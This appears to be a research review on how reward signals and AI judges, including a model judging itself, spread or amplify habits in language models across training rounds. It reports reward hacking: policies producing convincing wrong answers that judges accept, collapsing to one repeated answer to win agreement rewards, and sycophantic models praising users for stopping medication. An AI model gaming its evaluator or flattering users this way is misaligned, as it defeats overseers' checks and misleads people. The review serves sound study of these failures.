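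OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out training data that contained creature words. It also added an instruction to Codex to restrain GPT-5.5, after employees noticed the habit there during testing. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans mentions of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice in a prompt that OpenAI had posted online earlier in the week, before it explained the problem. Such an instruction hides the habit without removing it from the weights, and OpenAI published a command for users who wanted to switch the goblins back on.

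The case is good evidence that a habit favoured by a reward can reach another generation of models and outlast the feature it came from. It's unclear whether a model was rewarding its own habits, because OpenAI doesn't say what produced the Nerdy reward. Playfulness is hard to score with a fixed rule, so a language model may have scored it. That model could have been closely related to the model being trained or unrelated to it. A reward model trained on people's choices could also have had the same bias.

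The model's own writing entered later training as fine-tuning examples to imitate, not as a source of reward. OpenAI doesn't report how much of the increase in GPT-5.5 came from those examples and how much from the reward. Separating the two effects would require training runs that use only the examples or only the reward.

### A judge from another developer

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes Evon, a model for English and eight Indian languages built on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano. Evon's judge started as Google's Gemma 4 and learned largely from comparisons labelled by Google's Gemini Flash. The judge therefore came from a different model family than Evon and had closer ties to Gemini Flash than to Evon.

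For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 answers. The team arranged them in a ring and had the judge compare each answer with its neighbours, which took 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed for every pair. Each answer appeared once in first position and once in second, to cancel out position bias. The judge reasoned about the two answers, scored both for helpfulness and had to rank one above the other.

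The resulting model, which Gnani.AI didn't release, improved by 13.2 points on a programming test and 8.8 on a test of knowledge and reasoning. But it also picked up a habit of answering in a full sentence when a question called for only a short phrase from a passage. The earlier model had returned the phrase alone. The new one typically added 9 to 17 tokens and lost 24–38 points on tests that penalize extra words. A full sentence may be more pleasant in conversation, and training seems to have carried that style over to tasks where it was wrong.

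Translation suffered more. When the target language was English, the share of output in the correct script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, and the model often copied the source text instead of translating it. Raj and colleagues suggest that training weakened a behaviour that the reward didn't preserve, but they didn't test the cause directly.

The reward also included a term for keeping to a consistent script. In an earlier experiment, the model had learned to answer English prompts in Indian scripts when the reward covered only Indian-language tasks, and the team had to add English examples to correct this. A similar imbalance could have damaged translation here. The team didn't run the judge without the script term, so the fall in translation performance can't be attributed to the judge's preferences alone.

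Another Evon model drifted in the opposite direction, although no judge graded its style. It was rewarded for solving mathematics problems, choosing the right option, formatting data correctly and using the right tools. None of these rewards required a particular language, but English answers earned more on average, mostly on the formatting and tool-use tasks. The share of Indian-language reading questions that the model answered in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. A reward can evidently produce a strong language habit just because that habit accompanies success on other tasks.

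Raj and colleagues also found that the form of the output confounded benchmarks for both the judge and the policy. A limit of 4,096 tokens cut off some of the judge's verdicts, which lowered its JudgeBench score from 88.3 to 83.7. In mathematics, the accuracy of the policy trained on rule-based rewards rose from 51.0% to 85.8%, but between 81% and 94% of the gain, depending on how it is calculated, came from putting the final answer in the box that the grader checked.

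With this confound, a judge can look worse, or a policy better, because of whether it finishes its answer in the expected format. This is separate from a shared taste in writing. The paper leaves the judge's taste largely untested. The judge outscored one about nine times its size on benchmarks, but nobody compared its verdicts with the preferences of people who speak the Indian languages involved.

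The team recovered 81% of the losses on the six affected benchmarks, including nearly all of the loss in translation, by using the model from before the judge training as a teacher. The newer model wrote answers, and the teacher supplied its probabilities for each next token. Performance on some other tasks fell slightly.

Moving the weights further in the direction the judge training had taken them increased the losses on short-answer questions by about a third. More training against the same judge might have had the same effect, but this test changed the weights directly, without a new round of rewards.

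### Where common tics come from

For most familiar tics, no developer has published an investigation like OpenAI's, so outside researchers have to infer the cause. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), Tom Juzek and Zina Ward considered several explanations for the overuse of words such as "delve" and "intricate" in scientific writing, including the choice of algorithm, the settings used to generate text and a preference among the people who rate answers. They couldn't determine how much each contributed.

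*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared how the base version of Llama 3.2-3B and a version with further instruction and preference training continued 9,853 medical abstracts. The further-trained version used "nuanced" about 84 times as often as the base model. It used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of those words more often than the original human writers did.

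Next, they made 30 pairs of abstracts. The two abstracts in each pair covered the same subject, but one used many of these words and the other used few. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where technology companies often hire raters, and kept 4,039 judgments after removing careless responses. Participants preferred the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

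Under the earlier formula with β = 0.1, that preference would increase the odds 2.6-fold over one full training run, far short of 84-fold. The raters were also comparing whole abstracts that differed in several words, and they chose the wordier version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase. Human taste may explain part of the general pattern, but it doesn't explain the increase in "nuanced". Juzek and Ward didn't test whether AI judges share the preference.

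The clearest evidence about AI judges comes from *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026), which studied the Mandarin version of "not X, but Y", a sentence pattern that denies one idea before asserting another. Five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as a sample of human writing. The contrast was correct but unnecessary in 52.8% of 307 model examples, often because nobody had suggested X, compared with 33.3% of 33 human examples.

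Peng and colleagues then changed the order to "Y, not X", which kept the content almost the same. Even where the contrast was unnecessary, three of five reward models preferred the original order in 68–77% of comparisons that weren't tied. A fourth preferred it less strongly, and the fifth preferred the new order.

Two language-model judges also favoured the original when nothing in the context called for the contrast. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave it 0.563 against the reordered version and 0.630 against one that only asserted Y. GPT-6.1 Sol's scores were lower, at 0.517 and 0.519. Neither judge favoured the pattern more when it was useful. Claude had also produced the initial labels, later audited by the researchers, that marked many of these contrasts as unnecessary. It could identify unnecessary contrasts when it followed a detailed set of tests, but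 it still rewarded the pattern when it judged answers as a whole.

Training could turn that preference into a habit. In five families of openly available models, the pattern was more common after fine-tuning than in the base model, and in the two families with a DPO version, it was more common still after DPO. In two public preference datasets, chosen answers were 14.7% and 26.5% more likely to contain the pattern than rejected ones. But most of these open models still used it less than people do. The overuse appears in commercial models, whose training data and rewards Peng and colleagues couldn't inspect. They also didn't retrain any model to test the cause.

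A model can pick up a habit in pretraining, and later training can strengthen or weaken it. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) counted em dashes in essays by twelve models. The base version of Llama 3.1-8B used 0.49 per 1,000 words, and the version trained as an assistant used none. GPT-4.1 used 10.6, while a small sample of human essays averaged 3.2 and ranged from 0.3 to 17.1. Freeburg suggests that models first learn the habit from markdown, a way of formatting web text that uses dashes to mark divisions, and that human raters then reward it. Freeburg didn't test either idea and had no base version of GPT-4.1 for comparison.

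None of these studies traces a common tic to a reward supplied by the same model or a closely related one. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence up to October 2026 in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* and found few comparable measurements for the newest models and no settled explanation for overused words. Tics in commercial models can also be hard to track, because a company may change a model without changing its name. In September 2026, for example, Xiaomi replaced MiMo-V2.6-Pro with a version adjusted to repeat itself less and kept the same name.

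## Do traits grow over repeated rounds? Controlled tests, 2026

Outside researchers can't rerun a company's training to trace a tic's origin, but they can plant a trait in a small open model, train the model on its own answers for several rounds and measure the trait after each one. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) did this with seven traits in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. ("Idempotent" means repeating a step changes nothing further.) Preference training amplified traits when each round continued from the latest model, but mostly didn't when each round restarted from the original model. Imitation training rarely amplified traits.

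### A prediction from research on language change

Researchers on human language studied loops of this kind before large language models existed. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) models a chain of learners. Each learner hears sentences from the previous one, works out which language probably produced them, and speaks that language to the next. All the learners use the same method and start with the same *prior*, meaning how likely they consider each language before hearing anything.

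If learners pick a language at random, with probabilities given by their updated beliefs, the chain settles at the prior whatever the first learner heard, so it reflects the learners' bias without strengthening it. If learners always pick the most probable language, the result depends on how much they hear as well as on the prior.

Suppose there are two languages, the prior gives the first a 60% chance, and each sentence fits the speaker's language 80% of the time. In the long run, this share of learners speaks the first language:

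| Sentences each learner hears | Picks at random, by belief | Picks the most probable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 90% |
| 3 | 60% | 50% |

Two sentences can support opposite conclusions. The outcome then depends on the prior, which turns a slight bias into a strong one. With one or three sentences, the evidence always outweighs the prior, and the bias disappears.

In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) apply the second kind of learner to language models. They prove that after enough generations, belief concentrates on a single hypothesis at a peak of the shared prior. This may be only a local peak, so the chain may not reach the strongest bias. The proof assumes that every generation starts with the same prior, updates by Bayes' rule, picks the most probable hypothesis and passes on enough examples. A filter, such as a judge,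 can steer the outcome, but the proof treats it as ruling each hypothesis in or out. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that practical training breaks several of these assumptions.

In this theory, each generation starts afresh, so it describes restarted training better than continual training. It also concerns biases the original model already has. A trait planted through the first batch of data should fade if training restarts each generation and the original model is biased against it.

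Some evidence suggests that natural biases grow this way. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models on their predecessors' text for ten generations, restarting from the base model each time. Word forms became more regular in English, German and Turkish. A measure of how systematically sentence structure matched meaning rose for three generations and then fell, so even with restarts, not every property moves steadily in one direction.

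In a preference experiment, also by Ren and colleagues, Llama 2 7B wrote several answers to each prompt, another language model acted as judge and ranked them for helpfulness, and DPO trained the policy on the best and worst. Answers kept getting longer, and became much longer than those of a model trained with ordinary RLHF. The growth slowed when the researchers told the judge that it was "a laconic agent" that preferred concise answers, and the policy stayed about as helpful. Stronger instructions to favor brevity made the policy less helpful. Since changing only the judge's instructions changed the growth, it must have come partly from the judge's preferences, not entirely from the policy's own prior.

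### Seven planted traits and one scorer

Roe and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a small set of examples of one trait, then used this seeded model to supply the data for the next cycle. They tested seven traits. Two were styles, a mystical, effusive tone ("bliss") and superstitious optimism ("lucky"). The others were sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, pessimism about shares in the chipmaker NVIDIA, and "misalignment", which they taught with examples of reckless financial advice.

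Each model answered 12 questions that gave the trait being measured room to appear, such as "I have a job interview tomorrow. Any advice?" GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 1 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. A run counted as amplification if the trait score at cycle four or later was at least 15 points above the seeded model's, a threshold meant to exceed the scorer's noise. Under this rule, one high cycle is enough, and a seeded model that starts above 85 can't qualify however extreme it becomes.

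### Imitation usually held the trait steady or lost it

In the imitation tests, each cycle restarted from the original model and trained it on the previous model's answers. Traits mostly persisted or faded. With enough data, the bliss trait lasted at least 20 cycles without growing. The lucky trait grew when seeded with 24 examples and collapsed with 26. When the models trained on free-form documents instead of chat answers, traits grew in 12 of 270 trials.

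The exceptions were hard to reproduce. With the same seeded model and new random choices afterwards, 43 of 170 repeat runs amplified the trait, and 36 of those 43 involved hopelessness. With a newly trained seeded model, only 1 of 170 runs amplified it. That figure probably makes amplification look harder to reproduce than it is, because many of the new models never picked up the trait.

Continuing training from the latest model made little difference to imitation, didn't change the overall pattern for hopelessness, and produced no significant amplification with documents. So continual training isn't enough by itself to amplify traits.

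Other researchers have found worse results from imitation. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained the much older GPT-2 on its own political text and found that it moved steadily to the right, even with measures that limited the decline in quality. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), Qwen3 14B learned repeatedly from its own responses to harmful requests, with feedback from a simulated user as extra information. The user praised refusals and never pressed for compliance, yet the model became progressively more misaligned. Neither loop used a judge's reward, but both results are reasons not to assume that imitation is always "mostly idempotent".

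### Preferring the newest model's answers

For the preference tests, Roe and colleagues studied four of the traits in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model. In the first cycle, they ran DPO on 100 pairs, with the planted example as the chosen answer and the original model's answer as the rejected one. In every later cycle, the latest model wrote the chosen answers and the original model wrote the rejected ones. They then trained the latest model on these pairs with DPO, using that same model as the reference.

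The lucky and bliss traits grew strongly, reaching extreme levels in some runs. Misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew at all. Trait scores were close to the original model's at first, so the model could easily have passed an audit in the first cycle or two. A bias too small for GPT-4o-mini to detect was enough to start the growth.

They varied several parts of the procedure:

- **Number of pairs.** They tried 40, 80, 120 and 160 pairs per cycle. The lucky trait amplified in every run with 80 or more.
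- **Strength of the penalty.** They tried values of β from 0.025 to 0.4, where a lower value allows larger changes. Coherence fell sharply in three lucky runs, at β = 0.025 with 120 or 160 pairs and at β = 0.05 with 160.
- **Learning rate.** Amplification also occurred at higher learning rates, but the models became quite incoherent.
- **Source of the rejected answers.** Taking them from the model two cycles back, instead of the original model, still gave reliable growth in the lucky trait.

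The restarted version used the same kinds of pairs but began each cycle from the original model. Neither the lucky score nor the misanthropy score rose significantly. Keeping the learning rate constant, instead of lowering it during each cycle, raised the lucky score slightly. Amplification appeared only with both a constant rate and a much larger set of pairs, and even then the score stopped rising after the second cycle.

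### Why restarting worked, and when it might not

This only appears to match the earlier argument about multiplying odds, in which restarts with a fixed judge prevent a tic from compounding. The preference in this experiment always favoured the newest model, so it changed as the model changed, and the algebra then gives less reason to expect restarts to prevent compounding.

Take any two texts. The first wins whenever the newest model wrote it and the original model wrote the second. The more the newest model favours a text compared with the original, the more often that text wins. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the labels therefore amount to a reward of

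r(y) = log π_newest(y) − log π_original(y)

This is the same internal reward that made accuracy collapse in the plain self-rewarding runs of the CREAM experiments. Now let L be the amount by which the trait's log-odds exceed their value in the original model. If every cycle trained all the way to its optimum, the change over one cycle would be

continual: new L = L × (1 + 1/β)

restarted: new L = L × 1/β

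With β = 0.1 the factors are 11 and 10. Restarting would hardly help, which is not what Roe and colleagues found.

The likely reason is that each cycle did very little training. In the main runs the model saw at most 160 pairs, once each. If a cycle covers only a fraction f of the distance to its optimum, the factors become 1 + f/β and f/β. Suppose the original model shows a trait in 2% of answers and seeding doubles the odds. With β = 0.1, the trait then develops like this:

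| Training in each cycle | Seeded | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 | Cycle 4 | Cycle 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual, 5% of the distance | 3.9% | 5.5% | 8.9% | 17% | 41% | 80% |
| Restarted, 5% of the distance | 3.9% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Restarted, 15% of the distance | 3.9% | 5.5% | 8.9% | 17% | 41% | 80% |

On this account, restarting protects a model only while each cycle's training is light. This fits the one restarted setting that produced amplification, which used much more training per cycle, although the table doesn't explain why the growth stopped so soon. The arithmetic also matches the results poorly when the rejected answers come from two cycles back. At 5% of the distance, each cycle would add half as much as the one before, and the trait would level off at 7.5%, but the real runs amplified it reliably.

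Roe and colleagues recommend limiting how many DPO cycles build on one another, which seems sound for settings like theirs. But restarting may not give the same protection if a developer trains hard on preferences that track the latest model.

### Amplified traits damaged the writing

Models usually became less coherent as their traits grew. In one imitation run, the lucky trait reached roughly the top of the scale, with answers that were mostly repeated emojis. Models with the hopeless trait got stuck repeating apologies. Roe and colleagues see this loss of coherence as a natural deterrent, because nobody would keep using a model that was so obviously broken.

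In most continual DPO runs, GPT-4o-mini's coherence scores fell only a little, so the deterrent mostly didn't apply. The range of plausible next words, measured separately, widened as the trait grew, so the model wasn't just repeating one answer. The range narrowed sharply in the three runs that lost coherence.

But by the fourth cycle, the average sentence had become far shorter, a change in style that barely affected the coherence score. One bliss answer consists almost entirely of short statements such as "You aren't the storm. You're the shore." These closely resemble the "not X, but Y" pattern that Peng and colleagues studied in Mandarin. Roe and colleagues didn't count that pattern, and it may have come from the planted examples. Still, a loop that spreads one trait can evidently also spread traits that nobody is scoring.

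Harmful responses can also be harder to notice when a model still writes fluently. In some imitation runs, sycophantic models kept writing readable text as they praised users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils.

### How far this resembles self-reward

The newest model's answer always won in training, as if picked by a judge with complete self-preference. No actual judge was used, and real judges are much less partial. If a habit appears in 40% of the newest model's answers and 2% of the original model's, always choosing the newest answer makes the habit 38 percentage points more common among chosen answers than among rejected ones. If a judge picks the newest answer 55% of the time, the gap shrinks to 3.8 points, so training favors the habit a tenth as strongly.

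The source of the answers also differs. In the self-rewarding method of Yuan and colleagues, the current model writes both answers, so training reinforces a habit less as it becomes common to all of them. Here, the rejected answers come from the original model, so the two answers continue to differ, which may help explain why some traits became extreme. The experiment shows what happens when training consistently favours the latest model's answers, but not whether a model judging its own answers would favour them in the same way.

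Planted traits make cause and effect easier to see, but natural habits may behave differently. Natural habits are part of what the original model learned, so a restart restores them at full strength instead of removing them. In Llama 3.3 70B, for example, sycophancy scored about 20 before any seeding. The judge may also already rate a natural habit highly, whereas the labels here did not depend on quality.

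The DPO evidence also comes from a single small model. Roe and colleagues varied the DPO settings but repeated only the imitation runs with new random seeds. GPT-4o-mini scored every trait, using 12 questions per trait, and no humans rated the answers. The large rises in lucky and bliss are unlikely to be just scoring noise, because the printed answers are plainly odd. Smaller differences, such as the slight rise in misalignment, are less reliable.

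### Two rounds with a biased judge

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, ran two rounds with a judge. The policy and the judge were both copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's instructions said that it loved a certain animal. The policy wrote five continuations of a list of numbers. The judge chose the continuation whose probability rose most when the animal instructions replaced neutral ones, and rejected the one whose probability rose least.

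The researchers then trained one model on these choices and another on the same choices reversed, and asked both for their favourite animal. The table shows the difference between the two models' preferences for the judge's animal.

| Animal | Imitation, round 1 | Imitation, round 2 | DPO, round 1 | DPO, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.22 | 1.92 | 13.34 | 8.24 |
| Lion | 2.26 | 3.72 | 13.24 | 9.58 |
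| Panda | 1.35 | 1.92 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

Imitating the judge's choices widened the gap in the second round, while DPO narrowed it, nearly the reverse of the pattern in Roe and colleagues' experiments. A judge with a constant bias should widen the gap by about the same amount each round, so the gap after the second round should be roughly double the gap after the first. It didn't grow that much in any of the six comparisons. Two rounds are too few to establish a trend, and Magistrali and colleagues don't explain the decline, but the result shows that continual DPO with a biased judge won't necessarily amplify the bias.

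The method of judging mattered even more. The transfer failed when the same model, biased only by its instructions, instead read two answers and named the better one. The model trained on its choices favoured the target animal more than the reversed model did on only 0% of questions for cat, 12% for lion and 34% for panda. Using a judge with the bias trained into its weights improved the transfer for lion and panda, but it still failed for cat.

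*J-Zero* (2026) describes a longer loop that trains its own judge. When the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 check the labels, it agreed with more than 60% of them in every round for one of the two kinds of training pair. This is some evidence against a judge drifting on its own, but the check tested agreement about which answer was better, not a shared taste in style.

### Reinforcement learning with a judge from the same model

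Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, ran the test with GRPO instead of DPO. The policies were small Llama and Qwen models that wrote lists of numbers or invented syllables. The judge was the policy's own base model, instructed or fine-tuned to favor one animal, and the reward for each list was the probability the judge assigned to it. To isolate the effect of the animal, they trained a matching policy with a judge that favored a different animal.

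Across 48 combinations of model, judge, text and animals, the researchers found a clear shift towards the judge's animal in 17 and a borderline shift in one more. The effects in those 18 cases were small, with the ratio between the two animals' probabilities differing by about 2% to 18% between the matched policies. The researchers sampled the policy's actual answers in twelve cases. The answers changed in only two, and neither change was significant after correction for the number of tests. The shift disappeared when the researchers removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed.

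Judges from the other model family, and larger judges from either family, produced no clear shift in any single combination. Their scores reflected their animal preference, but they favoured different lists, which didn't push this policy towards the animal. This gives a more specific reason why a closely related model might be a riskier judge than an unrelated one.

The planted animal preference accounted for only 0.4–4% of the judges' total effect. The same-model judges' scores correlated at 0.98 or higher with the policy's own probabilities, so training mainly made likely outputs likelier, as the earlier algebra predicts for a judge that rewards predictability. Quality would count for more if the judges were scoring ordinary answers. The experiment also covered only a single 80-step run with a fixed judge, so it can't show whether the small shift would grow if the trained policy became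 the next judge.

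## Judges that accept convincing wrong answers, 2024–2026

Programs can check answers to mathematics problems, so researchers can compare a judge's approval with the truth. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small model on its own verdicts about grade-school problems. By the end of training, the model accepted 94% of its answers, although only 20% were correct.

### Essay scores that rose without training

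A judge's scores can diverge from quality even when no weights change. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) gave 23 college application essays to GPT-3.5, which acted as both judge and author. The judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 against a written rubric and suggested improvements, the author rewrote it, and the cycle ran five times. Three people scored each version with the same rubric, and nobody scored two versions from the same series of rewrites. This was a stronger human check than the one used by Xu and colleagues, who had a single student score translations.

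The judge and the human readers gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the readers' scores, which fell in the last round. Another copy of GPT-3.5, which saw only one essay at a time, gave scores close to the readers'. The judge's inflated scores therefore came from its exchange with the author, not simply from using a model as the judge.

The gap between the model's scores and the readers' was clear only when both roles saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it grew when they shared three rounds instead of one. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. GPT-4's scores were also higher than the readers', but by less, and the readers' scores rose in the later rounds.

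### When the model's own verdict is the reward

In the Countdown puzzle, the player combines given numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, into an arithmetic expression that equals a target, such as 19. Checking an expression is easier than finding one, so a model might be able to judge answers that it struggles to produce.

Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, trained Qwen 2.5 7B on this puzzle with GRPO, using a frozen copy of the model as judge. They tried four sets of instructions for the judge. Under three of them, the model being trained found wrong answers that the judge accepted, and the judge's scores increasingly diverged from the answers' actual correctness. Under the most explicit set, the model improved by about 20%, as much as a model rewarded by a program that checked the arithmetic. But they had refined those instructions to reduce false approvals,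 and finding false approvals requires a way to check the answers.

The policy improved even though the judge made mistakes on simple integrals, accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones in about 10% of cases each. In another experiment, the model wrote its own practice integrals, solved them and judged the solutions. It reached 43% on a qualifying exam for MIT's Integration Bee, an 8% improvement, and then levelled off. GPT-4o scored 42%, but the exam has only 20 questions, so the difference means little. Simonds and colleagues suggest that updating the judge might get the model past the plateau, though that would also allow the judge's standards to drift.

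*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) also used a model's own verdicts as rewards on Countdown. The rewards became less accurate around step 200, as the policy began to exploit the judge, and then recovered. True performance rose throughout, so a policy that temporarily exploits its judge doesn't always collapse.

### When agreement is the reward

A model can also reward itself without judging its answers, by answering a question many times and rewarding every answer that matches the most common one. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 32 answers per question. At first the model improved about as fast as one trained on the correct answers.

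On a set of 17,398 harder problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had started writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every question. This maximized the reward, which was based on agreement among the model's answers.

Answers that match the majority earn 1 and the rest earn 0, so by the earlier algebra a full round of training multiplies the majority answer's odds by exp(1/β). He et al. prove that the majority answer's share approaches 100% if the same answer stays in the lead and each update raises its share. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and notes that the outcome is reward hacking whenever the leading answer is wrong.

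He and colleagues compared agreement with four rewards based on the model's confidence. All five eventually failed under nearly every setting, but they left different habits behind:

- Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens favoured short answers, because each extra token lowers the product. The model became too brief.
- Averaging the model's uncertainty over the tokens favoured repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. The model padded its answers.
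- Majority voting and a measure called self-certainty declined more slowly.

The same model could become terse or repetitive depending on how the researchers turned its confidence into a score, so it didn't have to start with a preference for either.

Shafayat and colleagues could stop training near the peak by checking accuracy on a small labelled set. Training stayed stable, with similar performance, when they took the majority answers once from the original model instead of updating them. Using only the easiest third of the problems prevented collapse over three passes through the data. *Co-rewarding* (2025) added rephrased versions of each question, and the accuracy of the votes held steady in three Qwen models, whereas it fell sharply with plain voting.

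### A judge that approved almost everything

Zhou used explicit verdicts and measured the gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth. A Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. It then accepted or rejected each answer without seeing the correct one, and DPO trained it to prefer accepted answers over rejected ones. Each run had two such rounds.

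Qwen3 normally solves these problems easily, so Zhou turned off its reasoning mode and required a final answer with a short explanation in a fixed format. This kept accuracy low and left many wrong answers for the judge to assess. A program checked the answers against the correct ones, but neither the judge nor the training used the results.

On 1,319 test problems, the share of the 4-billion-parameter model's answers that the judge accepted rose from 71.6% before training to 93.8% after, averaged over three runs. The share that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The gap between the two was already 51 percentage points before training and grew to 74.

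To find out whether the judge or the answers had changed, Zhou had the original model judge wrong answers from before and after training. On a smaller set of problems, it accepted 65% of the earlier answers and 89% of the later ones. Since the same model judged both sets, the wrong answers had become more convincing, whereas in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* scores had risen because the judge changed.

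A control run used the same data and algorithm but rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than 1 point. In the matching run with the judge's reward, the pass rate rose by 14 points while accuracy stayed flat. This is good evidence that the judge's reward, not DPO alone, inflated the pass rate.

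The more convincing answers were not consistently longer or shorter. In the Qwen runs, the wrong answers the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than those it accepted before. Zhou also repeated the experiment with Gemma 3-12B as both policy and judge. The pass rate rose in three of five runs, and in those three the answers became longer, with 40–44% reaching the length limit, up from 14%. The other two runs showed no pass-rate inflation.

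### Why strong models showed a smaller gap

The size of the gap depends on how often the policy is wrong. Let a be the policy's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge's pass rate is then

pass rate = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

Subtracting a gives

judge–truth gap = (1 − a)f − a × m

The gap is at most 1 − a, because f cannot exceed 1 and the last term can only reduce the gap. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model had a = 0.209, f = 0.651 and m = 0.036, so the gap was 0.515 − 0.008, or about 51 points. If the judge had accepted every answer, the gap would have been 79 points.

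| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning allowed | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points | – |

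The negative figure means the judge accepted fewer answers than were correct. In the third row, the gap was small because a policy that could reason made few mistakes, but the judge still accepted more than half of them. A small gap can therefore reflect a capable policy instead of a careful judge, and the same judge could fail badly on harder problems.

The table's limits also assume that training doesn't reduce accuracy. When accuracy collapses, as it did in Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, the largest possible gap grows, so a high starting accuracy limits the gap only while the policy maintains it.

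### Why other judges didn't solve it

Zhou had several models judge wrong answers the model gave before and after training. If the model had learned only its own judge's weaknesses, a judge from another developer should have caught the errors. The figures come from one of the three runs.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own model | 65.1% accepted | 90.6% accepted |
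| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

After training, even the panel accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers over three runs, and 55% at best. Requiring a unanimous vote was hardly better than using Llama alone.

Zhou attributes this to a shared weakness: the judges all respond to how plausible an answer looks, so a vote among them can't reject an answer they all find plausible. The figures partly support this explanation. If the three judges had made their errors independently, the panel would have accepted 24% of the wrong answers before training and 47% afterwards. Shared errors therefore account for much of the panel's failure before training but only about 8 percentage points of it afterwards. Most of the later failure came from each judge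 accepting many wrong answers on its own.

Training with the three-judge panel as the reward increased the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%, and accuracy didn't change. Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, accepted 56% of the wrong answers before this training and 85% after.

### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to solve the problem itself and reject doubtful answers didn't help much either. It still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then made the judge write down its own answer and then compare it with the policy's, and counted the policy's answer as accepted only if the two matched. The share of wrong answers accepted fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer while writing its own.

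Both figures come from a set of 128 problems, where 1.2% is about one wrong answer, but the full test supports the result. When the judge solved all 1,319 problems without seeing the policy's answers, this rule accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones.

A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so it can't accept wrong answers more often than it errs on those problems. The Qwen judge was right 93% of the time, which puts the limit at 7%. Its acceptance rate was 71.9%, so its supposed check must have depended on the answer it was judging.

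Some of the improvement may have come from a higher token limit. In the Gemma experiments, the ordinary judge could write 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the problem could reason over 2,048. The task was also unusually favourable, because the judge could solve problems that the policy, with its reasoning suppressed, usually got wrong.

On harder problems, having the judge solve the problem first can make its verdicts less accurate. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and then selected programs that a judge accepted. When the model judged its own programs, the gap between its approval and the results of real tests was 59 points. Making it solve the problem first raised the gap to 64 points, because most of its solutions were wrong. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the same step cut the gap from 38 points to 23.

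The method also comes close to rewarding agreement between the judge and the policy. If the judge is a copy of the policy, it may make the same mistake and approve it. If the judge changes with the policy, repeated training could lead to the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw. Zhou acknowledges that the method assumes largely independent errors. When the training reward came from the judge's independent solutions, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over two rounds, but the policy's accuracy hardly changed.

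### A judge whose scores stayed below the truth

In one training run, a judge avoided inflation even though it saw the policy's answer and didn't commit to its own. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, built the judge from a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. It wrote no text and gave only the probability that an answer was correct. They averaged its probabilities over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", then used 1,024 labelled answers from other models to adjust the averages to match how often such answers were correct.

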